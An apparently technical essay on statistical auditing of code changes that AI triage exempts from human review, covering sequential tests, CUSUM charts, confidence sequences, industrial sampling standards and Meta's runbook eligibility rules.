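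Larger differences take fewer changes to detect. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5%, the margin in the compromise, takes about 4,700 changes per group. But if the outcome measured is escapes rather than reverts, people have to audit every change in both groups, which takes about 4,700 hours at half an hour per change. A company with hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes, such as Meta, could easily run the comparison using reverts. For most teams, a direct limit on the escape rate is more practical.

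### Vercel's stopping rule

Before its trial, Vercel set three conditions for ending it: a revert rate above 5.1% (three times the repository's baseline of 1.7%), more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, and negative feeling among the engineers.

The revert limit appears to apply to the whole repository, so changes that people still review dilute any increase among the skipped ones. With 58% of changes skipping review, and a revert rate of 0.2% for low-risk changes, skipped changes would contribute about 0.12 percentage points to the 1.7% baseline. The rest would contribute 1.58 points. If the rest stayed the same, the overall rate would reach 5.1% only when

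0.58 × skipped revert rate + 1.58% = 5.1%

which gives a rate of about 6%. The skipped changes would have to become 30 times worse before the rule ended the trial.

Phamous and colleagues also compare the upper limit of the 95% interval for skipped changes alone with a 1% safety threshold. That is a far stricter test. Among the 671 skipped changes, one revert would have put the upper limit at 0.84% and two at 1.08%, just over the threshold, while a 6% revert rate would have taken about 40 reverts. The post does not list the 1% threshold among the conditions for ending the trial, so it's unclear what Vercel would have done after a second revert.

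The 5.1% limit could still be useful as an emergency stop, for example if a faulty update made the classifier label everything LOW, but it is much too loose to serve as a tolerable rate. Even 1% is loose for a revert rate. On the invented team described earlier, only one escape in 16 led to a revert. At that ratio, a revert rate of 1% would mean that 16% of skipped changes were escapes, and 6% would mean that nearly all of them were.

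## How soon can an audit show that the escape rate has risen?

The plan of 299 audits produces one result, at the end of the quarter. If a new coding agent raises the escape rate in the second week, the team would rather find out before the thirteenth week. Recalculating the bound after each week's 23 audits would give earlier results, but it produces too many false alarms.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

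An alarm has to use a *lower bound*, the lowest escape rate still compatible with the sample. The upper bound doesn't work because it stays above 1% for the first 12 weeks even if the auditors find no escapes. When the one-sided 95% lower bound is above the tolerable rate of 1%, the team has good evidence that the escape rate is too high. The lower bound passes 1% if the auditors find two escapes in the first 23 audits, three in the first 46, or seven in the full 299.

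Suppose the true escape rate is exactly 1%, so any alarm is false. A single check at the end of the quarter then gives a false alarm 3.2% of the time. The figure is below 5% because escapes come in whole numbers, and the alarm has to be set at seven because six or more would occur more than 5% of the time. If the team instead checks the growing total every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in the 13 checks is 9.6%, even though no single check has a risk above 5%. Judging each week's 23 audits separately raises the chance to 25%, because two escapes in any one week would set off the alarm.

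Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a drug trial before it ends. Klim McPherson explained to doctors that ten unadjusted checks raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each check brings it back to 5% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). His correction requires knowing the number of checks in advance, which is reasonable for a trial but not for an audit with no planned end. Someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to get a false positive eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

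### Wald's test, step by step

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, lets the team check the results after every audit. The team chooses two escape rates to tell apart, here an acceptable 0.5% and an unacceptable 2%. It also chooses the chance of each error, here 5% for raising an alarm when the rate is 0.5% and 10% for clearing the process when the rate is 2%.

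The test keeps a score that starts at zero. Each audit changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at 2% than at 0.5%:

escape: ln(0.02 / 0.005) = +1.386

clean change: ln(0.98 / 0.995) = −0.0152

The two risks determine where the test stops:

alarm: ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89

clear: ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25

The team keeps auditing while the score is between those limits. A score of 2.89 means that the results are 18 times as likely if the escape rate is 2% as they are if it is 0.5%.

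From the start, it takes 149 clean audits, or about six and a half weeks, to clear the process. An alarm takes at least three escapes, because two add only 2.77. Three are enough if they all turn up in the first 86 audits. Here is an invented sequence that ends in an alarm:

| Audits | Result | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 30 clean | −0.456 | −0.456 |
| 31 | Escape | +1.386 | 0.931 |
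| 32–57 | 26 clean | −0.395 | 0.536 |
| 58 | Escape | +1.386 | 1.922 |
| 59–78 | 20 clean | −0.304 | 1.618 |
| 79 | Escape | +1.386 | 3.004 |

The alarm comes at the 79th audit, in the fourth week. A test with a fixed sample size and almost the same risks of error would need 398 audits. Wald's test needs about 225 on average if the true rate is 2%, and about 254 if it is 0.5%. Its actual risk of a false alarm is only about 3%, because the escape that triggers the alarm usually raises the score well past 2.89.

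The test is less informative when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates. If the true rate is 1%, the test takes about 363 audits on average and ends in an alarm 32% of the time. A team that needs to distinguish 1% from a slightly higher rate would have to choose two rates closer together and do many more audits.

Hospitals use the same test to watch for unsafe treatment. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* lists the test's built-in allowance for repeated checks as one of its strengths. In a code audit, the test suits a decision with a clear beginning and end, such as whether to keep a new triage model after a trial period.

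The test is less suited to permanent monitoring, because the escape rate can rise after the process has passed. Continuing to update the score doesn't solve this. After a year at an escape rate of 0.5%, the score would average about −9.8. If the rate then rose to 2%, the score would need roughly 1,000 more audits, or ten months, to reach the alarm threshold.

### Watching for a change at an unknown time

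A *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum) solves that problem by never letting the score fall below zero. The version for yes-or-no results is the *Bernoulli CUSUM*. It can use the same scores as Wald's test:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 1.386 for an escape, or − 0.0152 for a clean change)

A long run of clean audits therefore can't offset a recent rise in the escape rate. The chart has an alarm limit but no limit at which the process is declared acceptable, so it runs until an alarm. About 91 clean audits cancel one escape, so the effect of an isolated escape fades within a month and only a cluster triggers an alarm.

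According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the Bernoulli CUSUM chart's first major field of use was surgery, where it tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that it detects a change in the defect rate substantially faster than grouping results into samples and charting the share of defects in each. The invented team should therefore update its score after every audit, not once a week. It should also enter the results in the order the lottery drew the changes, since an auditor who reads the suspicious ones first would create a cluster of escapes.

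Because the chart never stops on its own, it will eventually give a false alarm at any escape rate above zero. Designers describe it by the average number of audits before an alarm, which should be high when the rate is acceptable and low when it has risen. With the alarm limit at 2.89, the averages are:

| True escape rate | Audits until the alarm | Weeks at 23 audits a week | Escapes merged by then |
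|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,273 | 142 | 164 |
| 1% | 666 | 29 | 67 |
| 2% | 199 | 8.6 | 40 |
| 4% | 81 | 3.5 | 32 |

These figures hold if the score is at zero when the rate changes. If a recent escape has already raised the score, the alarm comes sooner.

A rate of one false alarm every 142 weeks means about a 30% chance of one in any year. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) shows a stricter approach for a hospital with one operation a day, using simulation to find the limit that keeps the risk of a false alarm over a year to 5%. For the invented team, the limit that keeps the risk to 5% would be about 4.8. The average delay at an escape rate of 2% would then rise from 8.6 weeks to 15, by which time about 69 escapes would have merged. Which limit is better depends on how much work an alarm causes. If an alarm only leads to extra audits, the lower limit seems better.

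Teams don't have to calculate these limits, because *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* (Bourke, 2018) provides tables for an equivalent chart and a way to extend them to normal defect rates as low as 0.01%. A bigger difficulty is knowing the team's normal rate. If the team assumes 0.5% when the true rate has always been 1%, the alarm will sound about every seven months even though nothing has changed.

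### Bounds that stay valid at every look

Managers may want a dashboard to show the current bound as well as a score. An ordinary 95% bound isn't valid for this, because its guarantee holds only at a sample size fixed in advance, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each audit, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate, so the team can look as often as it likes and stop at any time.

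Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, build confidence sequences from imaginary bets. To test whether the escape rate could be as high as p, the team starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next change will be clean. With a moderate bet, the stake changes as follows:

clean change: multiply by 1 + 0.5p

escape: multiply by 1 − 0.5(1 − p)

If the true rate is p, these bets break even on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the true rate is higher than p, the bets lose on average, so the 5% limit still holds. When the stake reaches 20, the team can therefore rule out p and every higher rate.

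For p = 1%, that takes 601 clean audits instead of 299. After one clean quarter, the bound would be 2.0%, about twice the ordinary one. In return, the test can continue after an escape, which roughly halves the stake and takes another 137 clean audits to make up for. Raising the bet from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the requirement to 376 clean audits, but each escape then takes nearly 200 more to make up for. With the largest possible bet, 299 clean audits are enough, as in the original plan, but a single escape permanently reduces the stake to zero.

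The team can change the size of the bet during the audit, provided that it does so before seeing the next result. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop sequences whose width narrows towards zero as results accumulate. If the escape rate is stable, a team that keeps auditing can therefore eventually get an upper bound close to that rate.

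Like the bound from a pooled quarter, a confidence sequence can hide a recent rise. The hypothetical team could therefore use a confidence sequence on its dashboard to show how high the escape rate could be, restart it whenever the triage model or policy changes, and run a CUSUM alongside it to detect a rise.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same theory to audits of AI systems and sometimes reach a firm conclusion after only 20 observations. Random code audits can't be expected to work that quickly, because Zhou and colleagues let the auditor search for a group of cases on which the system performs badly. That search can legitimately show that such a group exists, but it can't measure average performance. At an escape rate of 2%, 20 randomly audited changes will usually include no escapes.

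### How many escapes merge before the alarm

If the escape rate rises to 2%, the team's 23 weekly audits will find 0.46 escapes a week on average. Starting from a score of zero, an alarm requires at least three escapes, which take about 6.5 weeks to find. In that time, about 1,500 changes skip review, and 30 of them are escapes.

That figure of 30 doesn't depend on the escape rate. A team that audits one change in ten finds one escape in ten, so about 30 have merged by the time it has found three, whether the rate is 2% or 10%. A higher rate only makes the 30 arrive sooner. To reduce the number, the team has to audit a larger share of the changes:

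| Audits a week | Weeks to find three escapes | Escapes merged by the third find | Average weeks to a CUSUM alarm | Escapes merged by the alarm | Weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 6.5 | 30 | 8.6 | 40 | 142 |
| 46 | 3.3 | 15 | 4.3 | 20 | 71 |
| 115 | 1.3 | 6 | 1.7 | 8 | 28 |
| 230 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.9 | 4 | 14 |

The CUSUM takes longer than the first column suggests because three escapes spread over 150 audits are not close enough together to trigger it. The last column assumes a true rate of 0.5% and the same alarm limit, so a team that audits more also gets false alarms more often, unless it raises the limit and gives up some of the gained speed. Drawing the sample at the end of each week adds half a week to every delay, plus the time auditors take to review the sample.

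Missed defects can more than triple the delay. If auditors recognise only half of escapes, a true rate of 2% looks like 1%, and the CUSUM takes 29 weeks on average to signal instead of 8.6. About 133 escapes merge in the meantime. Designing the chart around the rates that auditors would record, 0.25% and 1%, shortens the delay to about 17 weeks, but the team would have to know what share of escapes its auditors recognise.

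Auditing some strata more heavily also changes how soon the team would notice a rise in each. Under the earlier Neyman allocation, changes near the triage cut-off get 92 audits a quarter instead of 30, so the team would notice a rise there about three times as fast, but would take twice as long to notice one in documentation and tests. Each stratum then needs its own scores, because an escape near the cut-off is less surprising than one in a documentation edit.

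In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) propose responding to every error found instead of waiting for an alarm. People check all decisions in which the AI's confidence is below a threshold, and a random fraction of the rest. When they find an error in the random fraction, the threshold rises, so they check more decisions. When they find an error in a decision below the threshold, it falls slightly. Over time, the share of errors that nobody checks settles at a target the user chooses.

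The method needs many errors before its guarantee is useful. The unchecked share can differ from the target by an amount that includes 1 / (spot-check rate × number of errors). With one-in-ten spot checks and 30 escapes, that term alone is 1 / (0.1 × 30), or about 33 percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their main guarantees may be weak when errors are rare. The method also needs a numerical confidence score.

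### Faster signals that cover less

Incident reports and complaints can reveal a rise sooner than the audit because they cover every skipped change, while the audit covers a tenth of them. In an earlier example, people noticed half of the invented team's escapes within the quarter. At an escape rate of 2%, noticing half would eventually produce 2.3 reports a week, five times as many escapes as the audit finds. Reports would then be as informative as 115 audits a week, with an average delay of 1.7 weeks plus the time people take to notice each defect. If that time averages four weeks, an alarm based on reports would still come about three weeks before one based on the audit.

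This comparison assumes that people notice a constant share of escapes and that engineers trace every report to the right change. Customers may not report escapes like the renewal-date bug, so a steady number of reports is only weak evidence that the escape rate hasn't changed. After a worrying report, the team can audit more randomly chosen changes that week without distorting the CUSUM.

Counting the repairs made soon after a merge is even faster but far noisier. He and colleagues measured how often an author opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within seven days of a merge, and the base rate was 45.5%. Authors often fix bugs unrelated to their last change. AI-labelled changes had a follow-up fix 5.3 percentage points more often than others, but also a follow-up feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests their authors were simply busier.

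If the escape rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, and authors fixed every additional escape within a week, the share of changes with a follow-up fix would rise by at most 1.5 percentage points. Detecting a rise in that share from 45.5% to 47% would require about 17,300 changes from before the rise and as many from after it. The hypothetical team would need 75 weeks to collect each set.

Results from changes that people still review are no substitute either. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which companies release changes to AI products based on automated tests. Once a company stops running live experiments on the changes with the best test scores, those scores can stop predicting real improvements without any change in the results of the remaining experiments. Schultzberg proposes still running experiments on a random sample of the high-scoring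 changes. Random audits of changes exempted from review serve the same purpose in code triage.

### Audits that continue until the evidence is strong enough

With a CUSUM, triage continues unless there is evidence against it. Some election officials use the opposite rule and confirm a reported result only if there is enough evidence for it. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random until they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the procedure will fail to correct a wrong outcome. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes four such audits, apparently the first anywhere.

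The traditional form is a version of Wald's test, according to *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019). Waudby-Smith and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence and end the audit when the lower bound on the winner's share of the vote passes 50%. Close elections take longer to audit. In one of their illustrations, where the true share was exactly 50%, the lower bound passed 45% after 975 ballots but never passed 50%, so an audit of a claimed win would have continued to a full count. Officials can also switch to a full count at any time, and *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that this can't increase the risk.

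With a 5% risk limit, the invented team would need 145 clean audits to confirm that no more than 1% of one week's 230 skipped changes, or at most two, are escapes. It could audit 145 changes and read the other 85 if any of the 145 is an escape. At an escape rate of 0.5%, the team would have to read all 230 changes in just over half of all weeks. On average, it would read 189 of the 230 changes a week, which would take about 94 hours instead of the present 11.5.

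Applying the rule to a whole quarter is more realistic. A version of Wald's test that compares 1% with 0.2% would confirm the claim after 373 clean audits, plus about 200 more for each escape found. At a true rate of 0.2%, this would take about 620 audits on average, or 48 a week, roughly double the current number. At a true rate of 0.5%, however, escapes would set the test back almost exactly as much as clean audits advanced it. The team could easily read more than a thousand changes before confirming that the quarter's escape rate was acceptable, much as officials may have to count every ballot to confirm a narrow win.

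The rule is weaker for code than for elections for two reasons. First, election officials assume that a full hand count gives the correct result, but a full audit of code can miss escapes. If a week's 230 changes contain three escapes, auditors who recognise half of escapes will miss all three 12.5% of the time, even if they read every change. Second, election officials can correct a result before the winner takes office. For the same protection, a team would have to hold the week's changes until the audit had confirmed them, which might be worthwhile for a monthly release of software that is hard to update.

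## How should triage be tightened, and when can it be loosened again?

When an audit raises an alarm, the team has to decide which changes to send back to human reviewers and how long to keep doing so. If it decides case by case, deadlines will probably influence the decision. Factories have avoided this since the 1940s by fixing in advance which results make inspection stricter and which relax it.

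### Reading everything until a run is clean

Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, trace one of the oldest such rules to a 1943 paper by Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Labs. Under this rule, as described in *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), an inspector checks every item in order of production until i in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction f. At the first defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another i in a row are clean.

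For code triage, checking every item means that a person carefully reads every change marked low-risk before it merges. The fraction f is the chance of selection in the audit lottery. Suppose i is 50, f is 0.1 and the escape rate is 4%. Auditors will read about 167 changes on average before they get 50 clean ones in a row. The lottery will then pick an escape after about 250 more changes, of which auditors will have read 25. Over the whole cycle, they read about 192 of 417 changes, or 46%. In general, for an escape rate p,

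fraction inspected = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

where (1 − p)^i is the chance that i changes in a row are clean. If auditors stop every escape they read, the rate among merged changes is p × (1 − fraction inspected). For the invented team's 230 low-risk changes a week:

| Escape rate before the audit | Fraction inspected | Changes read a week | Escape rate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 11% | 25 | 0.18% |
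| 1% | 16% | 36 | 0.84% |
| 4% | 46% | 106 | 2.16% |
| 5% | 59% | 136 | 2.05% |
| 10% | 96% | 220 | 0.44% |

The outgoing rate peaks near 2.2%, when the incoming rate is about 4%. At higher incoming rates, auditors find escapes so often that they are reading every change most of the time, and fewer escapes get through.

A worst case of 2.2% is too high for a team that tolerates 1%. The team could keep f at 0.1 and require a clean run of 110, which brings the worst case just under 1%, or keep the run at 50 and raise f to 0.31. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military sampling standard, allows the same exchange and gives the example of a producer who would rather clear 50 items than 116. For code, the longer run takes much less auditing. At an escape rate of 0.2%, auditors would read about 28 changes a week with a run of 110 and f at 0.1, compared with 76 with a run of 50 and f at 0.31.

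The guarantee assumes that audits happen before the merge and that auditors miss nothing. The standards body ASTM (2021) defines average outgoing quality as what remains after inspectors have replaced every defective item they found. A team that audits after the merge can repair an escape but can't stop it from reaching customers. Missed defects weaken the guarantee even more. If auditors recognise half of escapes and the true rate is 4%, they read only 23% of changes, and 3.5% of merged changes are escapes. At a true rate of 10%, 7% of merged changes are escapes. There is no longer a worst case, because auditors miss half of the escapes even when they read every change.

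CSP-1 also gives nobody a reason to fix the cause of escapes. A stratum with an escape rate of 4% would alternate between reading every change and sampling for as long as the plan ran.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

The main international standard for sampling lots does include a point at which sampling stops. It is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), usually known as ISO 2859-1. The current edition, the third, dates from January 2026 and replaces one from 1999. Inspectors begin with normal inspection and switch to a stricter or lighter plan depending on how recent lots have done. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the conditions:

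| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots fail |
| Tightened to normal | 5 lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 lot fails |
| Tightened to no sampling at all | 5 lots fail during tightened inspection |

In the 1999 edition, under a plan with an acceptance number of 0 or 1, each lot that passed added two points to the score, and a failure reset it to zero. Reaching 30 therefore took 15 passes in a row, while two failures close together were enough to tighten inspection.

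SQC Online's chart isn't labeled with an edition. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 keeps all of these switches, and the only change to them that ISO lists is an added step called skip-lot sampling. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden (2026) wrote in April that ISO's editors had introduced errors into the approved draft, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check for corrections.

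Under skip-lot sampling, inspectors examine only two lots in five, chosen at random, if the previous ten lots have met set criteria. This would save the invented team about seven of the 11.5 hours it spends on audits each week. But at an escape rate of 2%, the team would need 16 weeks instead of 6.5 to find three escapes, so the time saved doesn't seem worth the delay.

The switching rules provide some of the protection that a single sampling plan lacks. ISO states that an acceptance quality limit (AQL) makes sense only in a scheme with switching rules. The earlier plan, with a sample of 125 and an acceptance number of 3, passes 48% of lots that have a 3% escape rate. But a series of such lots would trigger tightened inspection after about four on average.

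Suppose the team treats each week as a lot and fails any week in which its 23 audits find an escape. The table compares the switch to tightened inspection with the CUSUM chart, the running score that raises an alarm when escapes cluster.

| True escape rate | Chance that a week fails | Average weeks until the switch | Average weeks until a CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 34 | 142 |
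| 1% | 21% | 13 | 29 |
| 2% | 37% | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 4% | 61% | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The ISO rule triggers a little faster than the CUSUM when the escape rate is high, but it gives four times as many false alarms when the escape rate is an acceptable 0.5%. The CUSUM is the better trigger unless tightening adds very little work.

ISO's condition for loosening, which here means five clean weeks, is too weak for this team. Five clean weeks amount to 115 clean audits, which put an upper bound of 2.6% on the true rate. Even if that rate were 2%, there would be a 10% chance of the next five weeks all being clean. Fifteen clean weeks, the old requirement for reduced inspection, would lower the bound to 0.9%.

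### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

ISO makes tightening automatic but lets a responsible authority decide whether to allow reduced inspection. A software team can copy this by letting an alarm tighten triage without a meeting and requiring a named person to approve any loosening.

The ISO scheme also applies separately to each producer and each production process. Vandenbemden notes that "supplier" in the revised rules includes internal suppliers, so a coding agent or a type of change could reasonably have its own state. The invented team might use three:

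| State | Changes that triage marks low-risk | Next switch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Merge without review, and auditors read one in ten | To tightened, after a CUSUM alarm |
| Tightened | Merge only after a careful reading | To normal, after 299 clean changes in a row and approval by a named person |
| Closed | Go through ordinary review, and nobody counts towards a return | To tightened, once engineers have repaired the cause |

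A stratum would close once readers had found an escape in five separate weeks while it was tightened. The stratum of changes near the triage cut-off, with 23 changes a week and an escape rate of 4%, would reach that point in about eight weeks.

Full reading produces evidence quickly because every low-risk change is audited. If the escape rate has fallen to 0.2%, a clean run of 299 takes about 410 changes on average, or 18 weeks for the changes near the cut-off. At a rate of 1%, it takes about 1,900 changes, or 83 weeks. The run has to come from careful half-hour readings, since five-minute approvals would produce a clean run at almost any escape rate.

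Loosening triage slowly makes sense when reviewing a stratum costs less than the escapes it prevents. On the earlier figures, three months of unnecessary review near the cut-off wastes about $15,000, while wrongly skipping review for the same period causes about $120,000 in harm. Three months of reviewing documentation and tests costs about $75,000 and prevents less than $1,000 of harm, so an alarm there should first lead to more audits, and to full review only if those audits confirm the rise in escapes.

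It is better to have a few large states than many small ones. With 12 states, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one will tighten for no reason. Small strata also take months to qualify for loosening. Agents that run on the same underlying model are best grouped together, since they are likely to share weaknesses.

### Meta's track-record rules

Meta already keeps a separate record for each kind of automated change. Its tool RACER uses *runbooks*, which are saved prompts for particular jobs, such as removing dead code or repairing broken tests. Adams and colleagues describe four conditions that decide how much freedom a runbook gets in RADAR, Meta's automated review system:

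- Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents. It must also have a low revert rate, a low rate of rejection by human reviewers and a minimum number of merged changes.
- It can merge only a limited number of changes a day through RADAR. The caps range from 10 to 2,000, and a runbook with a good record can get a higher one.
- A runbook on an approved list can merge changes from the safest 50% by risk score, while others are limited to the safest 20%.
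- Runbooks on a permanent blocklist can't merge changes through RADAR, and nor can those with certain words in their names, such as "test".

The minimum number of merged changes matters because a runbook that has hardly run will have no incidents on record. Adams and colleagues don't specify the minimum. A runbook that merged 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident would have an upper bound of 0.5% on its incident rate. At 2,000 changes a day over the same period, the bound would be 0.0025%.

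The daily cap limits the damage while people are still tracing a problem. If a faulty runbook runs for two weeks before anyone connects it with an incident, it can merge at most 140 changes under a cap of 10 and 28,000 under a cap of 2,000. A new coding agent could start with a low cap for the same reason.

A change that fails any of RADAR's checks goes to a human reviewer and can still merge. A runbook with too many reverts can therefore presumably improve its record under human review, unless it is on the blocklist. This is a good way to loosen triage because the evidence comes from changes that a person has also read.

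The record counts only incidents, reverts and rejections, so a runbook that introduced the renewal-date bug could still have a clean record. Adams and colleagues also say that if two runbooks make identical changes, one could lose its eligibility because of past reverts. If the changes are identical, the difference may be due to bad luck or harder code, and combining the two records would give a better estimate.

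### When an audit finds an escape

Suppose an auditor finds the renewal-date bug in a refactor that correctly skipped review. Engineers should first fix the bug, by reverting the refactor if nothing depends on it yet and patching it otherwise. The failing test that confirmed the bug also helps prevent a repeat.

Next, the team should search earlier merges for the same fault, starting with other changes from the same agent, model and batch. The lottery selects only one change in ten, so a repeated mistake probably has copies that no auditor has read. Suppose the faulty change converts dates, as do 59 others among the quarter's 2,990 skipped changes. Reading those 59 takes about 30 hours and turns up four more escapes. The team repairs them but leaves them out of the audit's count.

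The team then has to decide why the bug got through. There are three likely explanations, and each calls for a different response.

An audit can find an escape by chance even when few changes escape. At an escape rate of 0.2%, the quarterly audit finds at least one escape almost half the time, but two or more only 12% of the time and three or more only 2%. A single escape with no similar ones is therefore a reason to repair the bug and leave triage alone. CSP-1 would tighten triage anyway, which is reasonable only where reading every change takes little effort.

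Four escapes among 59 date changes is a rate of 7%, far above what the team expects elsewhere. The policy had a gap because it treated all refactors alike when some were much riskier. Requiring human review for date conversions would add fewer than five reviews a week, or about 2.3 hours. Requiring it for every interface change and refactor would add 92 reviews and 46 hours, nearly all on changes unrelated to the fault.

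If several escapes have nothing in common except a recent date or the same coding agent, they suggest a general decline, and no narrow rule will exclude the next one. The team should then tighten triage for the whole stratum or for everything that agent writes. Pan's advice on tianpan.co to review the rest of a failed batch is most useful in this case.

If the team narrows the exemption policy to exclude categories where the audit found escapes, it needs a new sample to test the narrower policy. Suppose six of the 299 audited changes were date conversions, including the quarter's only escape. If date conversions must now go to a reviewer, the other 293 changes contain no escapes, which seems to give an upper bound of 1.0% on the escape rate. But every escape belongs to some category that the team could exclude afterwards, so this method would make every failed quarter look clean.

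Misrouting calls for a different repair:

| | Policy allowed the change to skip review | Policy required review |
|---|---|---|
| Defect that review should have stopped | Repair the defect and reconsider the policy | Repair the defect and correct the classifier |
| No such defect | No action | Correct the classifier |

Suppose "speed up search" skipped review although it contained a database migration, and the policy already excluded migrations from exemption. A fixed rule that sends any change with a migration file to a human would solve the problem, but adding more exclusions to the policy would not. The team can also search the file lists of all past merges in minutes to find every other migration that skipped review. When a category can't be identified by its files, as with changes to login logic scattered across the code, engineers may have to rewrite the triage prompt instead. That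 alters which kinds of change skip review from then on, which affects how much the team can conclude from its old audits.

### When the model, prompt or policy changes

At Ona, the head of product design and engineering has to approve any change to the triage criteria, the evaluation logic or the review prompt. Stark reports that swapping the AI model also counts as a material change to the policy. This rule is sensible because an escape rate describes the changes that particular authors wrote and a particular model let through.

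Stark also argues that governance matters more than the choice of model: "Swap the model and the system still works." The approvals and records would still work, but an upper bound measured under the old model may be wrong for the new one, even if the new one is better overall. For example, a more capable model might correctly recognise more changes as harmless but also let through a few dangerous ones that the old model sent to people.

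Some of the evidence can survive, depending on what changed:

| What changed | Which old audits still count |
|---|---|
| Triage model or prompt | Those of changes that the new version would also mark low-risk |
| Policy now covers more kinds of change | Those of the kinds it already covered |
| Policy now covers fewer kinds | Those of the remaining kinds, unless the team chose the exclusion because of escapes in the same sample |
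| Authoring agent | Those of changes by other authors |

A team can find out which old audits still apply to a new triage model by running the model on last quarter's 5,200 merged changes, in the versions the old model saw. Suppose the new model marks 2,900 of them low-risk, including 2,600 of the 2,990 that skipped review. About 260 of the 299 audits will fall among those 2,600, and they are still a random sample of them. The other 300 low-risk changes had human review, so auditors can read a random 30 of them in their pre-review form. If all 290 audits are clean, the upper bound on the share of changes with problems among those the new model would have exempted is 1.0%. This takes 15 hours of new reading, compared with 150 hours for a full quarter of audits.

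This replay covers only last quarter's code, and authors may write their pull requests differently once they learn what the new model approves. The replay also can't help with a new authoring agent, because there are no old changes by that agent to read.

When the policy expands to exempt new kinds of changes, auditors should put those changes in their own stratum, because pooling them with the older kinds could mask a high escape rate among the new ones.

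All of this depends on knowing that something has changed. The supplier of a hosted model may update it without changing its name, so the team should pin the model version where it can and record the version with every audit.

### Restarting the count or discounting old results

Where the old audits don't clearly survive, the team can restart the count at zero or keep the old results at a reduced weight.

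Restarting gives a bound that depends only on the new process, but bringing that bound down to 1% takes at least a quarter. A team that changes its triage model every two months would complete only about 200 audits between changes and would never reach 1%.

Discounting is faster. If each old audit has a weight w between 0 and 1,

effective audits = new audits + w × old audits

and old escapes get the same weight. With w at 0.5, a clean sample of 299 from the previous quarter counts as about 150, so the team needs only another 150 clean audits, or six and a half weeks. However, if the old results turn out to be irrelevant, those 150 new audits support a bound of only 2%. A process with a true rate of 1% would pass 22% of the time instead of 5%.

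The team can't determine w from the data, because escapes are so rare that the old and new samples will often both be clean even if the escape rate has tripled. The team should therefore choose w by judgement, and do so before the change, because people who want to loosen triage will be tempted to choose a high value. A weight near 1 may be reasonable for a small prompt edit if a replay shows that nearly every label stays the same, but the weight should be zero for a new authoring agent.

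Restarting seems the better default for deciding whether to loosen triage, with a replay to salvage whatever audits it can. Discounted results are still useful for decisions where an error does less harm, such as how to divide next quarter's audits among strata.

Restarting the count should not also return a stratum to the normal state, because a team could then erase a failed audit by editing the prompt. A stratum that was tightened before the change should stay tightened until new evidence justifies loosening it, and a new authoring agent should start tightened too. Suppose such an agent writes 40 low-risk changes a week. Auditing one in ten would take 75 weeks to reach 299 audits. Auditing all of them would take 20 hours a week, but if they are all clean, the upper bound would fall to 5% within a week and a half and to 1% in seven and a half weeks.
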